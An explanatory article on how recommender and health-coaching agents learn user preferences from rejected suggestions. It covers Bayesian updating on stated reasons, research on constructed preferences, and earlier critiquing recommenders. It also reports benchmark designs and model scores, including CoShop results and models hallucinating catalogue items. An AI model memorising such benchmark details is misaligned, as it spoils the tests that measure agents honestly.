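# Learning what a user cares about by asking why a recommendation was wrong

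## What does a rejected suggestion tell an agent?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, using examples or watching what they choose. Every program that gives personal advice depends on it. These programs include the recommender systems that shops and streaming services use to pick products and films, and the behaviour support agents that remind people to take their medicine, help them eat better or coach them through an exercise plan. In one form of elicitation, the agent asks why the user rejected a suggestion, to learn which part of the user's situation it had missed.

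Suppose an agent suggests an hour at the gym at seven this evening, and the user says no. The suggestion, or recommendation, has features, which are properties the user may care about, such as how far away the gym is, what a visit costs, how crowded the gym gets and the time of the visit. The user has preferences about each feature, for example a short trip over a long one. Values underlie these preferences. They are the things a person considers important in life, such as health or family. A value explains preferences across many situations. Someone who puts family first may refuse the gym at seven, a late meeting and a weekend conference for the same reason.

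Researchers often express how good an option is for a user as a single number, its utility. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the option's score on one feature, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and each w is the weight that feature carries for this user. Suppose the gym scores 0.2 on distance, 0.3 on price, 0.1 on crowding and 0.9 on timing, while a workout at home scores 1 on the first three and 0.4 on timing. An agent that gives timing a weight of 0.7 and the other features 0.1 each computes 0.69 for the gym and 0.58 for home, so it suggests the gym. If the user's real weights are 0.7 for distance and 0.1 for each of the other features, the gym is worth 0.27 and the workout at home 0.94. The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it suggested the worse option because its weights were wrong.

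Those weights belong to the user model, the agent's stored picture of the user's preferences, values and circumstances. Commercial agents keep such models too. Google's AI health coach first asks about the user's goals, equipment, preferences and injuries, and saves the answers under "Coach Notes", where the user can read and delete them, according to Engadget's *A closer look at Google's AI health coach*. Google says the coach then makes daily suggestions based on the user's readiness, progress and the weather. Blake (2026), in *'The coach suggested I ditch my dog'*, reported users' complaints about its fitness advice, and the one in the title suggests that the dog mattered more to its owner than the coach's plan allowed for. Such a complaint is a critique, the user's own statement of what is wrong with a suggestion. Rejecting the gym as "too far" is also a critique, whereas answering only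 "no" is a refusal without a reason.

### Why a suggestion misses

An agent can't tell from a rejection alone what went wrong. In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why an agent that supports healthy habits may be misaligned, meaning that its support "does not match what the user needs or wants". The agent may have reasoned badly, or its user model may have been wrong from the start. The third reason is a change in the context (the weather, a birthday party), the user's internal state (mood, stress, physical condition) or the user's goals.

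Each cause calls for a different repair. Suppose the user model correctly records that the user wants to be home by eight, but the agent proposes a seven o'clock gym session because its planning leaves out travel time. Only the planning needs fixing. If the agent responded by noting "dislikes the gym", it would add an error to a correct model and still leave out travel time. Now suppose the user mentioned at set-up that there was a gym near the office, and the agent wrote down "likes gyms". The planning is sound, but the agent needs to remove the entry and anything it inferred from it.

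Changes need more care, because only some of them affect the agent's long-term model of the user. A snowstorm changes the context, so the agent should suggest something indoors tonight and check the forecast next time. After a bad night's sleep, the user may want a lighter session, and the agent can return to the usual plan once the user has more energy. But if the user has given up weightlifting to train for a marathon, the agent has to revise its model, which was once right but no longer is.

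Chen, Tielman and colleagues, in the longer preprint *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023), divide the talk along these lines. A "support conversation" deals with the plan at hand, for instance by rescheduling it. A "user model conversation" explores the person's motivation and may change the stored model. The two often overlap, since a request for a permanent schedule change affects both. They call the whole exchange an alignment dialogue, in which the agent and user try to achieve or maintain a match between the support and the user's need.

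Their example shows how easily an agent could pick the wrong repair. A user named John says he doesn't like his exercise schedule, and the agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so he asks for swimming and for suggestions in a more random order. If the agent had acted on its first guess, it might have reduced his exercise instead of varying it.

Even when a user gives a reason for rejecting a suggestion, the agent may not know what to correct. In *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025) consider a user who refuses a run because it is raining. The agent may not have detected the rain, in which case it needs only that fact. The user may prefer not to run in the rain but be willing to when there is no good alternative, in which case the agent should rank running lower on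 wet days but still offer it. Or rain may rule out running altogether, which would make dry weather a constraint, a requirement that an acceptable option must meet. A plain weighted sum handles constraints badly because a high score on one feature can always make up for a low score on another. Wolff and colleagues designed a dialogue that leads the user through the agent's reasoning to find the fault, but they had not yet tried it with users.

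Some refusals are not evidence against the suggestion. A user who skips the gym and regrets it the next morning has turned down advice that fitted their own goal. Chen and colleagues treat this gap between what people do and what they would like to do as a separate kind of mismatch, and note that what someone wants at a given moment may not be what their goals require. Acceptance can also mislead. In one scenario written for their study, the agent suggests cycling to work for health reasons, and the user does so, but to help the environment. An agent that took this acceptance as proof of an interest in fitness might suggest a spinning class next and be unable to explain why the user refused.

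### One evening or every evening

The most serious mistake an agent can make after a refusal is to treat an exception as a rule. In *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft, Chen (2026) describes a professional named Sarah whose fitness app suggests a run while she is in an important meeting, a workout during heavy rain, and, on other days, something reasonable that she lacks the energy to do. The app would log each of these as a dismissed suggestion. If it lowered its estimate of how much Sarah likes exercise after each dismissal, it would soon stop suggesting runs, even though she wants to get fitter.

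One defence against misreading a skip is to wait for repetition. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of personalised agents built from more than a million anonymised social-media events, nearly 64% of which were skipped items. A skip may mean dislike, or only that the user was busy or scrolling fast, so the team counted skips as dislike only when many similar ones came close together. For other signals, a claim about the user earned one point for each explicit action that supported it and half a point for each implicit one. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term intent needed only 3. The team found these thresholds by trial on its own data, so the exact figures don't carry over to a gym coach. Still, few people would let a coach suggest the wrong gym around twenty times, and a single question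 could settle the matter on the first evening.

Asking only helps if the agent stores the answer along with its limits. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for language-model agents that stores each belief about the user as a record with four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status (active, replaced by a later preference, or withdrawn at the user's request). The system stores a request for oat milk in one delivery with the scope "this delivery only", so the request doesn't affect later orders. An agent could store "Too tired for the gym" in the same way, with the scope "tonight only".

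Current models often use a stored preference when they should set it aside. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a stored preference and the same request in two situations, one of which called for setting the preference aside. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when offered a choice of replies, but when writing its own, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Users notice this too. After two months with Google's coach, Bhatia (2026) complained in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* that it "still remembers too much".

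An agent can also err by relying on preferences the user no longer holds. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests for this by tying each change of preference to an event in a simulated user's life and including the old preference among the possible answers, which reveals whether a model has failed to update. An agent therefore can't dismiss every surprising refusal as noise. It needs to know whether tonight's reason will still hold next week. In some of the dialogues that Chen and colleagues wrote, the agent asks the user this directly, although the people who read them found it an odd question for an agent to ask.

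### How much a reason adds

We can use probability to compare a bare refusal with an explained one. Suppose the user has one main concern, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to each of distance, price, crowding and timing. The gym is far away, expensive and crowded, but the time suits the user. Assume the user refuses with probability 0.9 if the suggestion fails on their main concern. If it doesn't, they still refuse with probability 0.1, because people sometimes decline for reasons the agent couldn't have foreseen.

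To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the starting probability of each concern by the chance that this concern would have led to a refusal, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. The product is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 each for distance, price and crowding, and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for timing. The total is 0.7, so distance, price and crowding each rise to about 0.32 and timing drops to about 0.04.

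Bits measure how much uncertainty remains. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so four equally likely candidates have two. In general, the uncertainty is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidates, where p is each candidate's probability. After the refusal, about 1.75 bits remain. The agent has learned very little except that timing is probably not the problem.

Then the user says "too far". Suppose stated reasons are right 80% of the time and the errors spread evenly over the other three candidates, at 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.067 each. Applying Bayes' rule again multiplies the probability of distance by 0.8 and the others by 0.067, then rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of distance rises to about 0.85, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.8 bits.

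| Main concern | At the start | After "no" | After "too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Price | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Crowding | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Timing | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty (bits) | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.80 |

The user's two-word explanation removed nearly four times as much uncertainty as the refusal did. More refusals of the same gym would not have closed the gap, because they would have left distance, price and crowding equally likely. With three equally likely candidates, the uncertainty cannot fall below about 1.58 bits.

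The agent learned so little from the refusal because the gym failed on three of the four concerns, which made a no likely from the start. Had it failed on distance alone, a bare no would have raised the probability of distance to 0.75 and left about 1.2 bits of uncertainty. A refusal is therefore most useful when the suggestion has only one thing wrong with it, but an agent that knows little about its user will seldom make such a suggestion.

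The advantage of a reason depends on how reliable reasons are. If they were right only 60% of the time, "too far" would bring the probability of distance to about 0.68 and leave 1.3 bits of uncertainty. At 25%, a reason would add nothing because it would be no better than a random pick from the list. The example also assumes that the true concern is on the list. If the user is staying in with a sick child, calculations over distance, price, crowding and timing won't reveal that, but the user can say it in one sentence. Working systems rarely calculate in this way. Lu and Guo's team, for instance, offers Bayesian updating as the rationale for HabitusMem, but the system computes no probabilities, and a trained language model writes its records directly.

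The same problem affects value learning, which means inferring what a person wants or considers important from evidence instead of programming it in. Much of that evidence has been behaviour, and Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why don't you do what you said you would?* that values are hard to infer from behaviour because people differ in their values and do not always act on them. Past behaviour is a particularly weak guide for someone who wants to change. A person might refuse a gym session because they value family time, thrift or rest, and in each case they would want something different from the agent next. "Too far" narrows the possibilities, but it describes only a feature of one gym. To infer a value, the agent would have to learn what the user wants the travelling time for.

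## Why do people often discover what matters to them only after seeing options?

The user who rejected the gym as "too far" had an answer ready. Many people would not, and some learn that they dislike crowded gyms only by walking into one. Whether asking "why not?" can work depends partly on whether users already have a preference and only need to recall it, or work it out while deciding.

### Retrieving a preference or constructing one

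According to the retrieval view, people have fairly well-defined opinions even if they have never put them into words, and careful questions bring those opinions out without changing them. In *Knowing What You Want*, first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called this view "an article of faith" among researchers who study values and attitudes. Classical economics has a stricter version, in which a person can rank all the options and picks the highest. Some current work on AI assistants also assumes the retrieval view. In the model in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), the assistant has to weigh what it would learn from a question against the annoyance of asking, but the user always knows the answer.

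Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed experiments that are hard to square with a stored ranking. In one, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet in one pair gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

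11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9

When people chose between the safer bet and the long shot, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did the same.

If people had consulted a ranking they already had in mind, choosing and pricing should have given the same order. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the amounts at stake, while choosing draws attention to the odds. In a later test, he and his colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The economists Grether and Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and designed their own to address thirteen objections, but the reversals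 remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people get that much practice at everyday decisions such as choosing a gym.

In another experiment, participants chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. An agent may likewise infer different weights for price and distance depending on whether it asks "Would you rather have the closer gym or the cheaper one?" or "How much cheaper would the distant gym have to be?"

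Slovic uses Payne, Bettman and Johnson's term "adaptive decision maker" for someone who builds preferences on the spot, using shortcuts that suit the task. A person might rely on the most important feature alone, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for extra reasons to back the option that is already ahead. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) attribute this to limited mental capacity, which often leaves consumers without well-defined preferences. Fischhoff raised the same doubt in the title of a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?" If people often lack such preferences, then measuring them is closer to what Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare to architecture rather than archaeology, because it helps build preferences instead of uncovering existing ones.

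Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, disputes the stronger versions of this claim. He agrees that context often matters but argues that much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge a feature in isolation or trade one off against another, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper may not know whether a "medium" pillow would suit them, yet have a stable liking for one after sleeping on it. A reply to Simonson, *Preference construction and preference stability*, argues that preferences can be both constructed and stable.

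Weber and Johnson argue in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that people assemble a preference from whatever they remember at that moment, rather than building it from nothing each time or reading off a fixed one. The question affects what they remember. Someone picking a CD thinks of its good points first, while someone rejecting one thinks of its faults first. Asking "Why not?" prompts the user for faults, so the answer may leave out everything they liked about the suggestion. Asking can also have lasting effects. In one set of studies that Weber and Johnson describe, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

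The middle position seems the most useful for an agent. Most people know roughly what they can spend and how far they will travel, and an agent can find that out well enough by asking. They are much less likely to have a settled view on a feature they have never had to think about.

### What people leave off their own lists

People can also have a preference that doesn't come to mind. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how completely people can list their objectives, the things they want to achieve by a decision. They chose decisions that participants knew well and had good reason to care about.

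In the first study, MBA students imagined they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked those that mattered to them. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their own lists, so that a difference in wording didn't count as an omission, and ranked their top ten.

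The second study repeated this with executive MBA students but had them wait a week before the ranking, so that they would be less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. The third involved students who were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to draw up their lists, got a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

| Average per participant | Business school, study 1 | Business school, study 2 | Summer internship, study 3 |
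|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, participants had left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked, including important ones. In the first study, 10% had not listed the objective they later ranked highest, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. In the second, the figures were 35% and 79%. On a scale of 1 to 9, the internship seekers rated the importance of the objectives they had listed themselves at 7.4 on average, and those they had only recognised at 6.8.

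Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that participants ticked extra objectives to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and people would hardly have given high ratings to objectives they had added for show. The internship seekers also gave an average rating of only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an objective none of them had mentioned, which the team added to check that they were paying attention. Laziness is also a poor explanation for the omissions, because in the first study the students who had listed few objectives did not recognise more of them later. The studies did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

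The team also describes a real case from the 1990s, in which Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the goals of a new company, Seagate Software, and prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and each executive had named about 14 of them on average, or 36%. The managers agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, since people may endorse a group's list without caring about every item on it.

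The results fit the retrieval view if people retrieve their objectives poorly without help. A student who spots "near family or friends" on a list of internship objectives probably cared about it beforehand, so the results don't prove that students constructed their objectives during the experiment. Either way, the effect on an agent that learns feature weights is much the same. If a user never mentions crowding, the agent may give it a weight of zero and attribute refusals caused by crowding to distance or price.

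More time didn't solve the problem for the internship seekers, but some prompts do help. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) compared several prompts in a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*. People listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Challenging people to do better also helped if they were warned that important objectives were missing.

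### Three ways to form a preference

Prompts of this sort rely on the user recognising the missing feature. *Beyond expert users* deals with people who wouldn't recognise it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) object to the common assumption that an agent is talking to an "expert user", who can answer any question about what they want, and instead propose a model called CoPref, short for co-constructed preferences.

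In CoPref, the user has a preference state, which is the set of features on which they have formed a preference so far. Let F be all the features that could matter and Sₜ the user's set at turn t. For an expert user, Sₜ = F from the start. A CoPref user begins with a small set, S₁, and the agent's messages can enlarge it:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features the agent has just raised in a way that suits their type}

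The distinction between search, experience and credence features comes from the economics of information. Users can say what they want from a search feature, such as price or size, when asked. With an experience feature, they have to see options before they know what they like. A credence feature requires background knowledge, such as how viscose differs from lyocell, so the agent has to explain it. Examples and explanations also work for search features, but a question alone never adds an experience or credence feature to the set.

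Saracay and colleagues illustrate this with a novice hiker who wants boots. The hiker states a size, a price and a colour, so S₁ = {size, price, colour}. They don't know that boots can run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs, the raised blocks on the sole, affects which terrain they can safely walk on. Suppose width is an experience feature for this hiker and lug depth a credence feature. If the agent asks "What lug depth would you like?", the hiker can't answer and the set doesn't change. If the agent shows a narrow boot next to a wide one and points out the difference, width joins the set. Once the agent explains what lugs do, the hiker can form a preference about lug depth based on where they plan to walk.

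The agent can now search on five features instead of three, and the hiker can judge the results on all five. Suppose the agent recommends five pairs of boots that all match on size, price and colour, but only one has the right width and lugs. If the hiker chose using only the original three preferences, they would have a one-in-five chance of picking the right pair. They might also reject the right pair without being able to say why, or buy a pair with the wrong width and realise that width matters only after getting a blister.

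To check the model against real people, the team recruited 25 participants by word of mouth and asked them to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each answered questions about the same ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Those who weren't sure got what they had asked for, then answered again.

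Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after getting examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of features that need explaining. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everybody.

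The study supports the claim that shoppers often can't answer a direct question, but it gives weaker evidence about why they could answer later. No comparison group answered the question a second time without help, so some people might have settled on a preference just by thinking longer. Participants also chose their own form of help, so we can't tell whether an explanation would have worked for someone who wanted examples. Typing "V-neck" after seeing pictures also doesn't show that the preference would last until the sweater arrived.

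### How agents did with users who don't know yet

CoShop, a benchmark from the same team, puts agents in conversation with simulated CoPref users. It covers clothing from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with 100 simulated users in each domain. Each user is based on a real customer, and the target is an item that customer bought or rated highly. The user starts with preferences on only about 4 of the 37 features that apply to a typical clothing target, and on fewer than 2 of 88 for films.

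The agent has up to five conversation turns to ask questions, show items and explain features. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and writes a report recommending five items. The user, simulated by the language model gpt-oss-120b, picks one using only the preferences formed by then. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the target item, so it can fail even if its report includes that item.

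Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time, averaged over the three domains, when it received the user's full preferences at the start. When it had to talk to CoPref users instead, its success rate fell to 27.6%, and no model passed 56% in any domain.

| Success rate with CoPref users | Clothing | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
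| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Stronger models did not consistently do better in the table, though newer models may well do so. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, had the best average, and its conversations also left users with preferences on the largest share of features. Saracay and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which questions alone were enough for every feature. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% there, but having to use examples and explanations as well lowered its average to 27.7% with CoPref users.

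Saracay and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between how often the agent lists the right item and how often the user picks it. The agent may leave out or misstate features that the user needs to compare the items, or the user's preferences may be too undeveloped to tell the target from similar items, even when the report is accurate. To separate these causes, the team reran the final choice with complete item descriptions, and then again with complete descriptions and a user who had all their preferences. Missing preferences caused most of the gap for every model except gpt-oss-120b.

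Those missing preferences cause most failures before the user sees the recommendations, because the agent can't search for something the user hasn't told it about. With clothing, GPT-5.2 left the target out of its five recommendations for 35 of the 100 users. Another 9 users saw the target but picked something else.

All the models asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, so no user formed a preference on a credence feature. The models had been told that some features need explaining, because their instructions included a summary of the three types. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. For instance, after one user asked for a film with a strong female lead, it asked how strict that requirement was. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed items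 that weren't in the catalogue in 47% of its conversations. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a user asked for more detail about an item and got the same features back.

Giving the models a user's past ratings didn't help. Replacing the models' item descriptions with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%. That gain may not carry over to people. A simulated user forms a preference on every suitable feature in a description, however long, but a real shopper faced with dozens of attributes would probably skip most of them.

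Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. A CoPref user needs only one suitable message to form a preference, and never forgets or revises it. Real people may need several attempts and may change their minds, so the benchmark is easier than reality in these respects.

In other respects the test is probably harder than serving real customers. The team used each customer's purchase history to classify features. A feature was a search feature if the customer chose it more often than its frequency in the catalogue would suggest, and a credence feature if it was rare in the catalogue or the customer tended to avoid it. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although most real readers can name an author they like without needing an explanation first. About a quarter of the features of a typical clothing target are also credence features,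 whereas participants in the sweater study seldom asked for explanations. The low scores are good evidence that these agents explained too little, but they don't reliably show how often the agents would fail real customers.

CoPref is also closer to the retrieval view than its name suggests. The simulated user has a target item from the start, and their preference on each feature is whatever that item has. The conversation affects which preferences the user becomes aware of, but can't change the preferences themselves. If Slovic is right, a real hiker who first sees three heavy leather boots might end up wanting something different from one who first sees three light ones. The benchmark can't detect an agent that steers its users in this way.

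### Asking "why not?" of someone who can't say

Suppose the user turns down the gym and, when the agent asks why, answers "I don't know, it just doesn't appeal." Repeating the question is unlikely to help, and the right next step depends on why the user can't answer. If they have a concern that hasn't come to mind, the agent can ask whether the problem is something like the place, the time, the cost or the other people there. If they have never compared gyms, the agent can show them two that differ mainly in size. If the suggestion was a training plan built around "zone 2 cardio", the agent may need to explain that this means exercise gentle enough that they can hold a conversation while doing it, before they can say whether they mind it.

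The agent has one advantage over a form that asks for preferences at the start, because the user may have learned something by looking at the suggestion it just made. Critiquing interfaces, which show people an option and let them say what should be different, use the same effect. But a description isn't always enough. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) warns that formal analysis can be unhelpful when people can't picture what an option would be like, and agrees with the organisation theorist James March that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. For the gym, the agent might suggest a single visit with no commitment, and ask again the next day.

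The user model should also record "I don't know" separately from "I don't care", because only "I don't care" is a settled answer that justifies a weight near zero. An agent that confuses the two will stop considering features the user hasn't formed a view on yet. The agent should treat a preference stated right after the user sees two examples as provisional, since a different pair might have produced a different answer. The same applies to a reason picked from the agent's list, because a user with no answer may choose one that sounds plausible.

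## How did earlier recommenders turn complaints into better suggestions?

Critiquing-based recommenders were the first systems to treat a complaint as the main source of information about the user. They show an option, let the user say what is wrong with it, and use the answer to pick the next one. *On the Evolution of Critiquing Recommenders* (McGinty and Reilly, 2010) gives "Show me more like item A, but cheaper" as a typical request. The idea goes back to 1982, when Williams and Tou's RABBIT system let users build up a database query this way. Much of the research was done between 1997 and 2010, on catalogues of apartments, cameras, computers and restaurants. Researchers assumed that people work out many of their preferences while looking at options, so they did not ask for a complete list at the start.

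*Dynamic Critiquing* (Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) divides each recommendation cycle into three stages: recommend, review and revise. FindMe, a family of systems that Burke, Hammond and Young described in 1997, used the simplest version of this cycle. Its apartment finder, RentMe, displayed an apartment with a few buttons, such as "cheaper", "bigger" and "nicer". If the user clicked "cheaper", the program removed every apartment that wasn't cheaper and showed one of those that remained.

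The buttons never changed, so "bigger" could stay on the screen when no bigger apartment was left, as Li Chen and Pearl Pu point out in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (2010). Each button also dealt with only one feature. A laptop shopper who kept clicking "cheaper" until the price was right might then find that the processor was too slow and have to undo several steps.

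Thompson, Göker and Langley (2004), in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*, replaced the buttons with speech. Their Adaptive Place Advisor helped people choose a restaurant, mostly by asking questions such as what type of food they wanted, and it treated each answer as a requirement. When no restaurant met all the requirements, it offered to drop one, for example by searching at any price. It also kept a user model from one conversation to the next, so it could skip a question about parking if the user never cared about it. Its users found a restaurant in less time and fewer exchanges than a control group whose version did not adapt. But in the sample conversation that Thompson and colleagues wrote, when the user turns down a restaurant with "No, what else do you have?", the adviser names another one without asking what was wrong with the first.

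### An apartment search in three cycles

RentMe's buttons were hard filters, which removed any option that failed the critique, however good it was otherwise. A soft penalty instead lowers an option's rank according to how badly it fails. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) gives the example of someone who wants at least 30 square metres but would accept slightly less. An apartment of x square metres gets a penalty of 0.2 × (30 − x) if x is between 25 and 30, no penalty above 30, and the full penalty of 1 below 25. At 28 square metres, the penalty is 0.4. The system adds up the penalties from all the critiques so far and shows the option with the lowest total.

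In their example, a student looking for housing starts by asking only for a low rent. She also wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so. Suppose the rent penalty rises evenly from 0 at 400 francs to 1 at 800, furniture adds 1, and each minute beyond ten adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The last three columns show each option's total penalty.

| Option | Rent | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
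|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | room | 17 | yes | **0.00** | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 500 | room | 32 | yes | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| C | 600 | apartment | 14 | no | 0.50 | **0.50** | 1.30 |
| D | 600 | studio | 5 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| E | 650 | apartment | 32 | no | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| F | 700 | studio | 2 | yes | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| G | 800 | apartment | 7 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

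In the first cycle the system shows A, the cheapest. The student sees the furniture and says she wants an unfurnished place. C and D now tie, and the system shows C because it comes first in the list. She replies that it is too far away and that ten minutes is her limit. In the third cycle the system shows D, and she takes it.

If the student had set a hard filter of 500 francs at the start, only A and B would have remained. Both are furnished, so her next critique would have left nothing to show.

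Viappiani and colleagues use the same list to show why a system needs to remember earlier critiques. Without that memory, the system chooses the option most similar to the current one among those that meet the latest critique. When the student asks for an unfurnished place, it moves from A to C. When she asks for somewhere closer, it moves to G, which is an unfurnished apartment like C. She then says G is too expensive, and the system goes back to C. The student can repeat this loop indefinitely without seeing D.

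Incremental critiquing, which Reilly and colleagues introduced in 2005, fixes this by storing each critique. The next recommendation must be similar to the last one and compatible with the user's earlier critiques. If a new critique contradicts an old one about the same feature, the new one replaces it, so a student who asked for something cheaper can later decide to spend more. In a trial with real users, storing critiques cut the number of cycles by up to 34%.

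Wishes about different features can also conflict, as when the closest places cost the most. The recommender should keep both wishes, because the user still holds them. Chen and Pu's 2010 system adjusts how much weight each feature gets. When a user picks a critique such as "cheaper but heavier", the system raises the weight it gives to price by 0.25 and lowers the weight it gives to heaviness by the same amount.

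### Ready-made critiques and the user's own

A critique can address one feature (a unit critique) or several at once (a compound critique). Dynamic critiquing, the 2004 method from Reilly's team, generates compound critiques automatically. It compares every remaining product with the one on the screen and looks for combinations of differences that recur. If many of the cheaper cameras also have a lower resolution, it can offer "cheaper but lower resolution" as a single choice. Of these combinations, it prioritizes those that fit few products, because choosing one narrows the search quickly.

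In one trial, users who actively picked compound critiques needed 6 cycles on average, compared with 29 for unit critiques. But users decided how often to pick them, so the people with short searches may have differed in other ways. Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008), in *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, also object to using search length as the only measure, because a quick search can end with the wrong product.

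They prefer example critiquing, in which users compose their own critiques and can say what they would give up in return. In their illustration, a user looking at an apartment ticks "bigger area" and marks distance and kitchen as possible compromises. The system finds another apartment at about the same rent that is five square metres larger but has a shared bathroom and adds ten minutes to the commute. The user then decides whether the extra space is worth it.

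Chen and Pu compared the two approaches in several experiments. In the first, *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents* (2006), people who composed their own critiques made more accurate decisions with less mental effort than people who chose from ones the system suggested. But 36.1% of participants preferred the suggested critiques, which they found easy to use and helpful for thinking about trade-offs.

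This led Chen and Pu to combine the two in *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* (2007). They recruited 36 people, mostly university students, and asked each to find a tablet PC or digital camera they would buy given the chance. The catalogues held 55 tablets with 10 main features each and 64 cameras with 8. Half the participants used dynamic critiquing, with buttons for unit critiques and three ready-made compound critiques per cycle. The other half had the compound critiques and a panel for composing their own.

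Afterwards, participants looked through the whole catalogue and said whether they preferred another product to the one they had chosen. If they kept their choice, the team counted the decision as accurate.

| | Ready-made critiques | Ready-made and own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions | 6 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Average number of cycles | 11.06 | 4.61 |
| Average time | 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
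| Perceived effort (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.06 |
| Confidence in the choice (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.0 |

When people had the panel, they composed their own critiques in about three quarters of their cycles. Of these critiques, 42% covered several features, and one covered seven. Most people also ended their search with a critique of their own. Chen and Pu infer that ready-made critiques help most at the beginning, when users know little about the products.

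The evidence for improved accuracy is borderline. Chen and Pu's t-test puts it just inside the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.05), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence for fewer cycles is stronger (p = 0.01). The version with the panel also returned several products after each critique, while the other returned only one, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing more products at once.

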